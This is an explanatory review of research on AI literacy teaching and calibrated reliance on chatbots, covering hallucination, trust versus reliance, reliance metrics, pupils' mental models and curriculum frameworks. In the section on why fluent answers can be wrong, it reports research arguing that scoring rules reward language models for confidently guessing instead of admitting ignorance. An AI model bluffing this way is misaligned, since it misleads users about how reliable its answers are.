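# Do early AI literacy programmes produce calibrated reliance on language models?

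## What is calibrated reliance on a chatbot, and how is it measured?

AI literacy programmes teach people what artificial intelligence is, how it works and how to use it with judgement. Since public chatbots arrived in late 2022, schools have built lessons around them. The lessons explain to children and teenagers how a chatbot, a computer program that replies to typed questions in ordinary prose, produces its replies and where it tends to fail. Part of the aim is for this knowledge to help pupils reject wrong answers and still accept right ones, since a chatbot that is usually right is no use to someone who dismisses everything it produces.

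A person with calibrated reliance on a chatbot accepts its answers when they are likely to be right, and checks or rejects them when they are not. Over-reliance is accepting a wrong answer, and under-reliance is rejecting a right one. A course can reduce over-reliance just by making pupils suspicious of every answer, but this increases under-reliance. Much of the difficulty in judging these programmes is telling this result apart from a real improvement.

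### Why a fluent answer can be wrong

A chatbot uses a language model, a very large mathematical function that assigns probabilities to text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers adjust the function until it gives high probability to the words that actually come next in an enormous collection of documents. In a second stage, post-training, they adjust it further so that it answers questions helpfully. To write a reply, the program takes the text so far, computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. This basic procedure does not look anything up in a store of checked facts, although some chatbots can also search the web.

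The procedure is very good at some things and unreliable at others, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference statistically. Spelling follows patterns that recur constantly in the training text, so language models rarely misspell words. A private person's birthday follows no pattern. Unless the date appears often enough in the training text, the model has no basis for choosing it over the 364 wrong dates, which fit the sentence equally well. The paper proves a lower bound on such errors that holds even if the training text contains no mistakes. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text occur exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should be wrong on at least about a fifth of birthday questions. In May 2025 the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Kalai's own birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. Three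 attempts produced three different dates, all wrong. Such plausible falsehoods are usually called hallucinations.

Post-training could in principle teach a model to reply "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models discourage this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either an error or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses scores higher than an otherwise identical model that admits when it doesn't know. They compare this to a pupil who bluffs in an exam because a blank earns no marks.

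A chatbot states a guessed date as confidently as a well-founded one, which makes it hard for the reader to tell them apart. Good grammar, neat structure and an assured tone are reasonable signs of competence in a human writer but poor evidence of it in a chatbot.

### AI literacy, trust and reliance

Long and Magerko (2020), in *What is AI Literacy?*, reviewed 150 documents and defined AI literacy as a set of competencies that let people critically evaluate AI technologies, communicate and collaborate with them effectively, and use them as tools at home, online and at work. The definition does not require programming. Their fifth competency is the closest to calibrated reliance. It involves knowing which types of problem AI handles well and which are harder for it, and using that knowledge to decide when to use AI and when to use human skill. The definition predates public chatbots and concerns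 the choice of a tool for a type of task. A pupil using a chatbot has usually made that choice already and has to decide whether to rely on a particular answer.

That decision is about reliance, though people often describe it as a matter of trust, and the difference determines what an evaluation has to measure. The distinction owes much to *Trust in automation*, in which two engineers, Lee and See (2004), reviewed research on how people work with autopilots, industrial controllers and similar machinery. They wrote that "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior". Trust is the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something, and reliance is what the person then does.

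Lee and See place trust within a chain from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. Other factors can intervene at every step. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not use it because there is no time to switch it on. Conversely, a pupil with homework due in ten minutes may copy an answer despite real doubts about it. A lesson could therefore change what pupils believe about chatbots, and even how much they trust them, without changing their behaviour.

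### Calibration and resolution

Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust in a machine and what the machine can actually do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities, and it can lead to misuse. In one of their examples, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to notice a faulty navigation system and drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Distrust is trust that falls short of the machine's capabilities, and it leads to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

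Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time and a pupil believes exactly that. The pupil's trust is perfectly calibrated on average. But if the pupil is 80% confident in every answer, whether it explains photosynthesis or gives a local councillor's birthday, that trust has no resolution, and the pupil can't tell which answers to check. Lee and See add specificity, which has two forms. Trust has high functional specificity when it attaches to particular functions of a system rather than the whole system, and high temporal specificity when it changes as the system's performance changes.

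Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured both calibration and resolution for language models, using probability estimates rather than questions about attitudes. They showed 301 American adults a question, a model's answer and the model's explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The multiple-choice questions were hard enough that most participants could not have answered them unaided. The researchers also recorded the probability that the model itself assigned to its answer, which users normally never see. Participants overestimated the models' accuracy, which is a failure of calibration. Their resolution was also poorer, since their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' internal probabilities did. Longer explanations raised participants' confidence even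 when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers matched the wording of the explanations to the model's internal probability, with hedged language for less certain answers, people's calibration and resolution both improved. The models tested (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) have since been superseded and the participants were adults, but the distinction between calibration and resolution also applies to pupils. It suggests that a lesson could improve one without improving the other.

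In *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026) propose making calibrated trust an explicit objective of teaching about machine learning. They argue that pupils who have no working idea of where a system fails will fall back on superficial cues. Their paper argues for a teaching method, and whether such teaching changes what pupils do with answers is a separate question.

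### Measures of behaviour

Most measures of reliance come from judge-advisor experiments, in which a person (the judge) answers a question, sees advice from a machine (the advisor) and then gives a final answer. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) traces the measures that developed from this design.

The simplest measure of reliance is the acceptance rate, or agreement fraction, which is the share of all decisions in which the person's final answer matches the machine's. It is easy to collect, but it also counts cases in which the person would have given that answer anyway. The switch fraction avoids this. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) defines it as the number of decisions in which a person changed their answer to agree with the system, divided by the number in which the two initially disagreed.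 For numerical answers, the weight of advice measures how far a person moves towards the advice, as a fraction of the gap between their first answer and the advice. A pupil who guesses that a river is 400 km long, sees a chatbot's figure of 600 km and settles on 500 km has given the advice a weight of one half.

None of these measures accounts for whether the advice was right. A pupil who switches to every wrong answer can have the same switch fraction as one who switches to every right answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026) make this their main criticism of the field in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, which reviews the 22 studies they found that did account for correctness. One approach in those studies is to report over-reliance and under-reliance separately, but 13 reported over-reliance and only eight reported under-reliance. A study that reports only over-reliance cannot show how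 often its intervention led people to reject right answers.

A stricter pair of measures counts only the cases in which advice could have made the result better or worse. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong. The choice of measure matters most when the person and the AI both start out wrong and the final answer is wrong too. The older scheme counts this as over-reliance, while the stricter one excludes it because the person may have relied on the AI or may have made the same mistake independently. The stricter measures also require a first answer from the person, so they can't be used when a pupil opens a chatbot before attempting the homework.

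Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object more fundamentally to judging reliance by whether each answer turned out to be right. If a chatbot is right 80% of the time on a kind of question and a pupil has no idea of the answer, accepting the chatbot's answer is sensible even when it proves wrong. They define the level of reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree, and then compare the person's results with those of a perfectly rational decision-maker with the same information. They attribute part of the shortfall to following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and the rest, which they call discrimination loss, to following it on the wrong occasions.

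### Discrimination and the acceptance threshold

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, makes a similar division with two numbers that are easy to compute from classroom data. Imagine that each chatbot answer strikes a pupil as more or less plausible. Right answers strike the pupil as more plausible on average, but the two kinds overlap. The pupil sets a line somewhere on this scale and accepts whatever lies above it. Discrimination, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is how far apart the right and the wrong answers lie on the scale. The acceptance threshold, written c, is where the pupil draws the line. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply the standard formulas to people who accept or reject AI advice:

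d' = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

c = −½ × [z(share of right answers accepted) + z(share of wrong answers accepted)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 90% becomes 1.28. A d' of zero means the person accepts right and wrong answers equally often and so cannot tell them apart. A negative c means the person tends to accept answers, and a positive c means they tend to reject them.

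Berger and colleagues applied the formulas to ten datasets covering over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, in tasks that ranged from diagnosing skin cancer to judging news headlines. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it contradicted people, they adopted its answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right and rejected it in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. Those averages correspond to a d' of roughly 0.4 and a c of roughly 0.6, which means that people discriminated poorly between right and wrong advice and also tended to keep their own answers. Most of the systems gave only a verdict, without a chatbot's persuasive prose, and the people were adults who already had an opinion, so pupils may well behave differently. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that everyone accepts AI advice too readily.

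### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. When a student rejects one of its answers, they work the question out alone and get it right half the time. Before any lesson, the student accepts 90% of the chatbot's right answers and 70% of its wrong ones, so they get 72 questions right by accepting its answers. They reject the other 14 answers, eight right and six wrong, and solve seven of those questions alone, for a total of 79 correct.

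If the student then takes lesson A, they accept 80% of right answers and 53% of wrong ones. If they take lesson B instead, they accept 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' | c | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any lesson | 90% (72 of 80) | 70% (14 of 20) | 0.76 | −0.90 | 79 |
| After lesson A | 80% (64 of 80) | 53% (about 11 of 20) | 0.77 | −0.46 | about 77 |
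| After lesson B | 90% (72 of 80) | 40% (8 of 20) | 1.53 | −0.51 | 82 |
| Accepting everything | 100% | 100% | undefined | undefined | 80 |

Lesson A cuts accepted errors by about a quarter, but the student ends up with fewer correct answers than before, and d' is unchanged apart from rounding. This is general scepticism, a stricter acceptance threshold without better discrimination. Lesson B cuts accepted errors further without reducing the number of correct answers, and d' doubles. Counting only accepted errors would make both lessons look successful.

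If H is the share of the chatbot's right answers that a student accepts and F is the share of its wrong answers that the student accepts, the student gets 50 + 40H − 10F questions correct. H has four times the weight of F because the chatbot gives four times as many right answers as wrong ones. Lesson A lowers F by 17 points, which gains 1.7 questions, but it also lowers H by 10 points, which loses four. These weights would change with a less accurate chatbot.

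Accepting every answer, as in the last row of the table, beats the untaught student. Guo and colleagues recommend using the better of the machine alone (80) and the person alone (50) as the baseline, which here means accepting everything. Moving the student's threshold for accepting answers barely improves on that. With a d' of 0.76, the student does best by accepting 99% of right answers and 93% of wrong ones, for a total of 80.2. To score clearly above the chatbot, the student has to get better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

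Whether general scepticism helps depends on what the student does after rejecting an answer and on how much harm a mistake does. Suppose that the student, instead of working alone, looks up every rejected answer in a good reference book and so gets 95% of those questions right. The totals become about 85 before any lesson, 88 after lesson A and 91 after lesson B. Lesson A now improves the total, but the student has to look up about 25 answers instead of 14 and still hasn't learned to recognise a wrong one. Scepticism also makes more sense where accepting an error does serious harm, as with a question about the dose of a medicine.

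The example also shows why it is not enough to subtract one acceptance rate from the other: the gap can grow even when the student's discrimination has not improved. The gap is 20 percentage points before the lesson and 27 after lesson A, but under the signal detection model it grows only because the student no longer accepts nearly everything. This assumes that the plausibility of right and of wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width. If real pupils depart far from that assumption, small changes in d' mean little. Short tests also make the measurements less reliable. One pupil's acceptance rate on 20 wrong answers has a standard error of about ten percentage points, and z has no finite value for a pupil who accepts all of them, so researchers have to average over many pupils or apply a correction.

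The scheme fits real chatbot conversations less well. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a reply can be partly right, that a user may adopt its framing but reject its conclusion, and that influence builds up over many turns with no single moment of acceptance. They suggest additional measures, such as whether users click on sources and ask follow-up questions, and how much of the chatbot's text remains in the final work. Records of checking would be especially useful for schools, because lessons usually urge pupils to check, and recording only whether they accept or reject an answer doesn't show whether they checked it.

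### What an evaluation can record

The outcomes of a course fall into four kinds, and they need not move together.

Knowledge is what pupils understand about the technology. Researchers can test it with questions that have right answers, such as whether a chatbot looks up its facts in a database, or they can ask pupils to rate their own understanding. The two methods measure different things, so a course may raise scores on one more than on the other.

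Trust is an attitude, and attitudes are usually measured with questionnaires. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 adults, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their experience of chatbot errors. Of those who used chatbots, 49% reported that their trust was unchanged, 20% that it had fallen a little and 31% that it had fallen significantly. Several said they trusted the program for everyday questions but not for important ones, which sounds like good calibration. However, these are self-reports, and the survey did not test whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones when deciding which to accept.

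Confidence is a person's estimate of how likely an answer, the chatbot's or their own, is to be right. It is closer to a decision than a general attitude is, and researchers can compare it with whether the answer was right, as Steyvers and colleagues did. Without that comparison, it reveals little. Raees and Papangelis conclude that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether a person's reliance was appropriate.

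To measure calibrated reliance, an evaluation has to give pupils a mixture of right and wrong chatbot answers, record what they do with each, and compare the results with those of similar pupils who have not taken the course. The right answers are necessary because a test made up only of chatbot errors would give full marks to a pupil who had learned to reject everything, and so could not distinguish that pupil from one who had learned to tell right answers from wrong ones.

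## What do students think a chatbot is?

Pupils need to doubt a wrong answer before they can reject it, and whether they doubt it depends partly on how they think the chatbot produced it. Researchers call a pupil's informal idea of how a chatbot works a folk model or a mental model. A pupil who thinks that a chatbot looks facts up will expect it to return nothing when a fact is missing. That pupil won't expect it to invent a journal article with authors, a title and a date, and may take such a detailed reference as proof that the search succeeded.

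Researchers have studied how children as young as seven, university students and the general public understand chatbots. The samples are small, except for one national survey of adults.

### Children's ideas of how AI reasons

In *Children's Mental Models of AI Reasoning* (2025), Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues asked children in Seattle how an AI would solve a set of visual puzzles. The puzzles came from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which AI researchers use to measure reasoning. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. The puzzles require no school knowledge, so children of different ages could discuss the same task.

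The first stage was a 90-minute session with eight children aged 7 to 14, all members of a university design group. They solved puzzles, talked about how an AI would solve them, and invented puzzles meant to be easy for them but hard for an AI. A seven-year-old asked for a circle made only of square pixels, because he thought an AI would insist on a perfectly round one. A nine-year-old wrote a multiple-choice question about how to start a relationship, because "AI doesn't know about relationships". An eight-year-old wrote a riddle about using a baseball bat to get out of a box (three strikes and you're out), and expected an AI to miss the joke. A 14-year-old drew a zombie, a witch, a unicorn and a ghost and asked which was the odd one out, a question she thought required human experience to answer.

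These children expected AI to fail at feelings, jokes, human concepts and unfamiliar formats. There is no report of any child expecting it to get a plain fact wrong, although a request for puzzles was unlikely to reveal that expectation.

The children's explanations suggested three models of AI reasoning, which the researchers then looked for in a larger group. At a university open day, 106 children in grades 3 to 8 (roughly ages 8 to 14) each tried at least two puzzles and then wrote down whether an AI could solve them and, if so, how. Two researchers sorted the answers independently and agreed closely.

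Thirty-four children (32%) had what the paper calls an inherent model, in which reasoning is simply something AI can do. One girl wrote that AI could solve the puzzles "cause they are robots and are very smart". Others pointed to its speed or hard things they had seen it do, such as tenth-grade calculus.

Another 34 (32%) had a deductive model, in which AI applies rules or knowledge it has been given. One fourth-grader wrote, "If the people who program it can, AI can do it too." The researchers also put in this group some children who thought an AI would find the solution, or similar puzzles, online.

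The remaining 38 (36%) had an inductive model, in which AI learns patterns from data. A sixth-grader wrote that "if it gets enough data to train, then it can learn".

The inherent model became less common with age and did not appear after grade 6, while the inductive model was the most common from grade 7. The relationship between grade and model was statistically significant and moderately strong (Cramér's V was 0.39, on a scale from 0 to 1). The trend is plausible, but the ages at which the models change are uncertain because the sample included only two third-graders and 21 children above grade 6 (13 in grade 7 and eight in grade 8). The researchers used a chi-square test, which becomes unreliable when many cells have expected counts below five, as half of the 18 combinations of grade and model did here.

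Experience with the technology did not explain the differences. About a third of the children had used a chatbot, and their mental models did not differ significantly from the other children's. The same was true for voice assistants, video-game AI and recommendation systems.

The task may have suggested some of the answers. The children had just been looking for patterns in grids, so a child who wrote that AI recognises patterns may have been describing the puzzle more than the machine. The researchers sorted all 106 answers into the three categories from the session with eight children. They looked for further categories and found none that recurred, but an answer such as "Because they are robots" may mean that the child has no explanation. Because the question was about puzzles, the study can't show whether the 38 children with an inductive model also think of a chatbot's factual statements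 as predictions.

### Children's ideas about chatbots

In *Ask Me Anything*, Vahedian Movahed and Martin (2025) questioned children about a chatbot they had just used. In spring 2023, 63 pupils at a public school in the north-eastern United States spent three to ten minutes with a program that answered questions about astronomy, dinosaurs and trainers. The pupils were in first grade (about seven years old) or grades 6 to 8. On the second day, 31 of the 40 participants completed a survey that asked how the chatbot answered their questions and gave four possible answers to choose from.

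Students most often described a chatbot as a smart computer program that learns from questions and answers, an option with 24 selections. "Not sure" received eight, a program that uses both answers from its makers and the internet received five, and a search of the internet received three. These counts add up to 40, but the paper's text mentions 32 selections, so they support only a rough ranking.

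Even the ranking is hard to interpret. No option mentioned predicting words, so a child who had that idea could not choose it. The most popular option could mean that the program learned from a large amount of text, that it stores questions and their answers, or that it improves with every conversation. The researchers counted every option except "not sure" as partly correct.

Some children asked the chatbot questions they could already answer. One seventh-grader asked how big a T. rex was and which dinosaur could fly, and decided from the correct replies that the chatbot was a credible source. This is a sensible way to test a person who claims to know about dinosaurs, but it proves less about a language model, which is most likely to be right about famous facts. Correct answers about T. rex are therefore weak evidence that the chatbot will be right about an obscure fossil.

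*Testing, Socializing, Exploring* (Belghith, Mahdavi Goloujeh and colleagues, 2024) describes nine focus groups with 24 American middle-school pupils. Some pupils approached ChatGPT mainly by testing it, while others socialised with it or explored topics that interested them.

### How university students explain false answers

University students have more to say about errors, partly because researchers have asked them directly. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) put three open questions to 63 final-year computer engineering students at Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi in autumn 2025. The third was why language models hallucinate. Fifty-two students answered it, and nine of them said they weren't sure. The researchers found four mental models in the answers.

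Some students described chatbots as search engines or databases. One wrote that models "check their dataset for the closest piece of data". On this view, the program makes something up when it can't find the answer.

Other students described a chatbot as a pattern predictor that chooses likely words without checking whether the result is true. This is close to how a language model works. Explanations based on text generation were the most common, and over 40% of the comments in that group mentioned probability or prediction.

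In a third model, which the researchers call ungrounded cognition, the program doesn't understand what it writes and can't tell when it doesn't know something. A smaller group blamed the user's prompt. They thought that vague or incomplete questions or instructions forced the program to guess.

The paper counts comments, not students, so it can't show how many students held each view. Some probably held more than one. One student explained that if a repeated question gets a different answer each time, the model is probably "guessing rather than recalling accurate knowledge". That remark combines the idea of a predictor with the idea of a database that the program sometimes retrieves facts from. The database idea appeared even among students who were finishing a technical degree and answering online, where they could have looked up how chatbots work first.

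*Impact of Criterion-Based Reflection on Prospective Physics Teachers' Perceptions of ChatGPT-Generated Content* (Sadidi and Prestel, 2024) covers 39 trainee physics teachers at a university in Dresden, who judged lesson material written by ChatGPT in spring 2023. Nobody asked them how ChatGPT worked, but many revealed their ideas about it in their comments. The most common idea was that it looks up stored information. One trainee said, "It's just a database", another said, "He looks up what is relevant in class 7", and some compared it to Google. None of them described a language model in any detail.

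The study gives no count of these remarks, and "looks up" may sometimes have been a figure of speech, but no questionnaire had suggested the idea to the trainees. Fifteen of the 39 had never used ChatGPT before, which was then only a few months old, so trainees today may know more.

Despite the database idea, they found faults in ChatGPT's answers. Using a list of criteria that included clarity and correctness, most criticised its plans for teaching energy and power, and they recognised that some of the pupil misconceptions it listed were nonsense. Their average rating of its answers fell from 3.16 to 2.66 out of 5, but the change was not statistically significant. They knew some physics and had studied how to teach it, unlike a pupil asking a chatbot about energy for the first time.

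### Adults' answers and the wording of questions

Adults in general have similar ideas. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) analyses a survey of 2,301 US adults, conducted in August 2025 by the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research. Asked what a chatbot does to answer a question, 45% said it looks up the exact answer in a database. Only 28% chose the correct answer, that it guesses the next words from learned patterns. Another 21% said it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% said a human in the background writes each answer. Regular users did no better than everyone else, with 27% choosing the correct answer and 44% the database. As with the children in Seattle, using the technology had apparently not taught people how it works.

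The survey also asked how AI systems learn to write, and 39% correctly chose reading huge amounts of text. Since only 28% were right about how a chatbot answers questions, at least 11% of the sample must have known that it learned from text but been wrong about how it answers. Someone can know that a program learned from millions of books and still imagine that it keeps copies of them to consult.

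People's ideas about chatbots are less distinct when they explain them in their own words. *Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) analysed focus groups of laypeople and found that they built their theories from terms such as "machine learning", their own experiences with chatbots, and analogies with familiar things. A search engine is an obvious analogy, since it also returns an answer when someone types a question. CNTI, a research centre on news and technology, interviewed people in the United States and India for *Where Information Comes From*. The interviewees had no clear vocabulary for how chatbots work, so they talked about "thinking" and "reading". People who use those words may believe that the program has a mind, or may just not know a better word.

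Both kinds of question can therefore create the mental models that researchers report. The four shares in the survey add up to 100%, so respondents with no idea must have either picked an answer or been left out of the count. "Looking up the exact answer in a database" is an easy phrase to agree with, and some of the 45% who chose it may never have thought about how a chatbot works before reading it.

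Open questions avoid this problem but may prompt children to form a theory they did not have before. This would fit the definition Dangol and colleagues adopt, in which people build mental models on the spot to explain something or solve a problem. The wording can also influence the answer, since asking how a chatbot "finds" its answers already suggests a search.

The software used in a study can also shape pupils' ideas about chatbots. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026), 115 pupils aged 8 to 18 built their own chatbots. The platform secretly replaced replies with plausible false ones when a pupil's instructions were unclear, unspecific or incoherent, and stopped once the instructions improved. A pupil might conclude from this that errors come from poor instructions. That describes the platform well, but it would mislead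 the pupil about ordinary chatbots, which also give false answers to clear questions.

### What each model predicts about errors

A person's folk model of a chatbot matters for reliance because it shapes where they expect mistakes. The table shows what each folk model implies if taken seriously.

| Idea of the chatbot | Errors a person would expect | Errors that would surprise them |
|---|---|---|
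| A naturally clever machine | Few, mainly with feelings and jokes | Simple facts stated wrongly |
| A program following rules or a script | Bugs, and questions its makers did not foresee | Fluent falsehoods that nobody wrote |
| A database or search engine | Missing or outdated information, and mistakes copied from a source | Invented sources and quotations |
| A learner that predicts from patterns | Plausible errors where examples are few or misleading | Errors on subjects with plenty of examples |
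| A writer without understanding | Errors anywhere | None in particular |
| A tool that depends on the prompt | Errors after vague questions | Errors after clear questions |

These expectations are inferred from people's ideas of what a chatbot is. None of the studies asked people with different ideas to judge the same right and wrong answers, so it is still unknown whether people apply their ideas in this way.

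People can also revise their mental model of a chatbot when it doesn't fit what the chatbot does. An ordinary database does not invent references, but nearly a quarter of the 87 comments about hallucination from Shoufan and Esmaeil's students concerned wrong or non-existent sources. Students who thought of the chatbot as a database had added a step in which the program fabricates an answer when its search fails. *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026) reports a simpler version among Finnish pupils, some of whom blamed strange answers on a failed web search.

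The repaired mental model implies that a chatbot is safe wherever information is plentiful. A university student made this argument in *Exploring undercurrents of learning tensions in an LLM-enhanced landscape* (2025), which compared chatbots with web search. The student didn't see how they could have picked up false information about the internet or power grids, "'cause it's such a known topic at this point".

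This is a reasonable rule of thumb. Kalai and colleagues' birthday example shows why facts that rarely appear in the training text are especially prone to error. But the rule applies to whole topics, while errors occur in individual statements. A chatbot's paragraph about power grids, a well-known topic, may also include the year a particular substation opened, which is much more obscure. Shoufan and Esmaeil add that models also make mistakes about well-documented facts, so a larger database would not solve the problem.

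Even the correct idea, that a chatbot predicts words, has limits. It gives students a reason to check rare details, but they still need to recognise which details are rare. Students who conclude only that the program understands nothing have equal reason to doubt every answer, which encourages general scepticism. The idea that everything depends on the prompt could be the least helpful, because the natural response to a doubtful answer is then to reword the question and ask the same chatbot again.

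### Do children trust chatbots more than people?

For questions about their own health, children mostly prefer people. In *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots*, a student research project at the University of Michigan, Murugavel and Girouard asked 125 children aged 7 to 14 to choose between pairs of sources. The children chose a doctor over a chatbot in 98% of cases, but chose a grown-up with no stated expertise over a chatbot in only 60%. In explaining that choice, 38% of the children referred to the credibility of the source and 29% to their beliefs about technology. They recognised that a chatbot is fast and perhaps accurate, but thought it can't have experiences or empathise.

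Children have good reason to want a person for health questions, but schoolwork may be different. Murugavel and Girouard note that in earlier studies children often preferred search engines and smart speakers to human sources. Their own study did not compare chatbots with search engines.

Very young children consider accuracy when they can judge it. Li and Yow (2024) had 120 Singaporean children aged three to five watch a robot or an adult name familiar objects, correctly or incorrectly, and then offer names for new ones. The children trusted an accurate robot about as much as an accurate adult. The older children distrusted an inaccurate robot and an inaccurate adult to a similar degree, while the younger ones distrusted the inaccurate robot more. However, the children could spot errors because they already knew what the familiar objects were called, whereas a pupil who asks a chatbot about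 something new usually has no such way to check its accuracy.

"Trust" may also mean something different to a child. In Ozturk and colleagues' study, pupils could set how confident their chatbots sounded, and those aged 10 to 13 chose significantly higher confidence than those aged 14 to 18. Some of the younger pupils deliberately built chatbots to give wrong answers and still called them trustworthy, because the chatbots did what the pupils had built them to do. Older pupils more often connected trust with openness about limits. The comparison involves only 24 younger and 15 older pupils, but it suggests that a younger pupil who calls a chatbot trustworthy on a questionnaire may not mean that its answers are right.

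### Does a folk model change trust?

Many writers assume that people who think a chatbot looks facts up will trust it too much. *How do people think AI works?* makes this argument about the 45% of Americans who chose the database explanation, but gives no figures on whether they trusted chatbots more than other respondents did. Vahedian Movahed and Martin asked pupils how their chatbot worked and whether they trusted it. They found high trust overall, but did not report whether it was related to how pupils thought the chatbot worked.

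Interviews offer some hints. *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025), a study of Chinese middle-school pupils, found that most had fairly high trust in chatbots, particularly for schoolwork, and that many thought of AI as objective and free of emotion. But when the pupils explained their trust, they said that chatbots were quicker and more capable than they were, rather than citing objectivity.

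*Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (2025) examined how adults picture the exchange of data between a chatbot and services such as hotel-booking sites. Adults with simpler pictures tended to have more trust and fewer privacy concerns, but this was trust in the handling of personal data, not in the correctness of the chatbot's answers.

A poor understanding can also go with less trust. *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Rapp and colleagues of how people react to nonsensical replies. People who had studied computer science or used language models heavily took the replies for mistakes and carried on. Novices thought the program was acting of its own accord, which they found uncanny, and some of their unease extended to AI in general.

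Seeing a chatbot as humanlike can also have more than one effect. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, investigated whether adults who attribute mental states to a language model trust it more. According to *The Embodied Hijack*, a paper on why people see minds in machines, attributing experiences such as consciousness to the model was related to trust in its advice differently from judging it intelligent. Asking only whether a chatbot is "like a person" in a questionnaire would mix the two.

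All of these studies observed ideas that people already had, so they can't show that the ideas caused the trust. Experiments with robots come closer. *The Minds That Matter* introduced children to robots described as having different kinds of mind. Children rated a robot with a thinking mind as intelligent and wanted to learn from it, while they saw a robot with feelings as kind. Since the researchers decided which kind of mind each robot had, the description must have changed the children's judgements. However, the descriptions contrasted thinking with feeling. A child who believes a chatbot is a database and a child who believes it predicts words may both picture a machine that thinks, so the result may not apply to the difference between those beliefs.

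## What do AI literacy programmes teach, and what do their evaluations measure?

AI literacy teaching is older than public chatbots, and the term covers very different lessons. *AI Literacy in K-12 and Higher Education in the Wake of Generative AI* (Gu and Ericson, 2025) reviewed 124 studies of schools and universities. Researchers had used the term both for kindergarten children interacting with social robots and for undergraduates learning to get good results from ChatGPT. Some courses explain how the technology works, some teach students to use it, and others discuss its effects on society.

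Some courses aim to make students effective users of AI, others aim to make them critical of it, and a few aim for neither. Gu and Ericson found five papers that justified teaching machine learning in schools by other benefits, including creative thinking, motivation, interest in science and a more positive attitude towards AI. A course could achieve all of these without making students better at judging a chatbot's answers.

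### The Five Big Ideas

The most influential plan for school lessons comes from AI4K12, an American initiative, whose founders set out five "big ideas" in 2019:

1. Computers perceive the world using sensors.
2. AI programs reason with the help of an internal model of their surroundings.
3. A computer can learn a task from data.
4. Developers find it hard to build AI programs that interact well with people.
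5. AI can affect society in both good and bad ways.

DeHoog and Zhu (2026) brought together 24 literature reviews in *Learning AI Early* and concluded that these ideas had become the field's main framework for what young learners should know about AI.

None of the five is about deciding whether to accept an answer. The third comes closest, because it can explain why a system makes mistakes. In a typical activity, children collect and label a small set of pictures, use them to train a program such as Teachable Machine to sort new ones, and then look at its mistakes. If all the cats in their set are white, the program may fail to recognise a black one.

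The picture exercise shows children where errors come from, but its errors are unusually easy to see because any child can tell that the black animal is a cat. A pupil who asks a chatbot about the causes of the Thirty Years' War may not know what a correct answer looks like, and the exercise doesn't help with that.

DeHoog and Zhu also describe activities closer to chatbot use, such as comparing the replies of different systems. They cite one review for the aim of teaching children to see AI as a tool shaped by human choices, not as an authority. Seeing AI this way may well make children more cautious, but it may not help them tell which answers to doubt.

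### The OECD and European Commission framework

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that also runs international school tests, has written a newer framework with the European Commission. They released a draft in May 2025 and the final version on 18 June 2026. According to Rowe's (2026) introduction to the final version on the framework's website, more than 2,000 people from over 100 countries commented on the draft.

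The final text, *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (OECD / European Union, 2026), lists 19 competences: seven on engaging with AI and four each on creating with it, managing it and shaping it. One is directly about reliance: pupils should be able to "evaluate whether AI outputs should be accepted, revised or rejected". The framework describes three levels of this competence, with a classroom example for each.

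| Level | What pupils can do | Classroom example |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Understand why they should verify AI output and how to do it | Compare an AI tool's solution to a maths problem with the method their teacher has introduced |
| Intermediate | Verify output against trusted sources and the needs of the task | Check AI-generated restaurant recommendations for a visitor to their home town |
| Advanced | Justify a decision to accept, revise or reject output | Check several AI interpretations of a historical event against sources and argue for the one they would use |

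Under this wording, good judgement can lead pupils to accept AI output, a possibility that a lesson consisting only of chatbot mistakes would leave out. The advanced exercise ends with pupils choosing an interpretation to keep.

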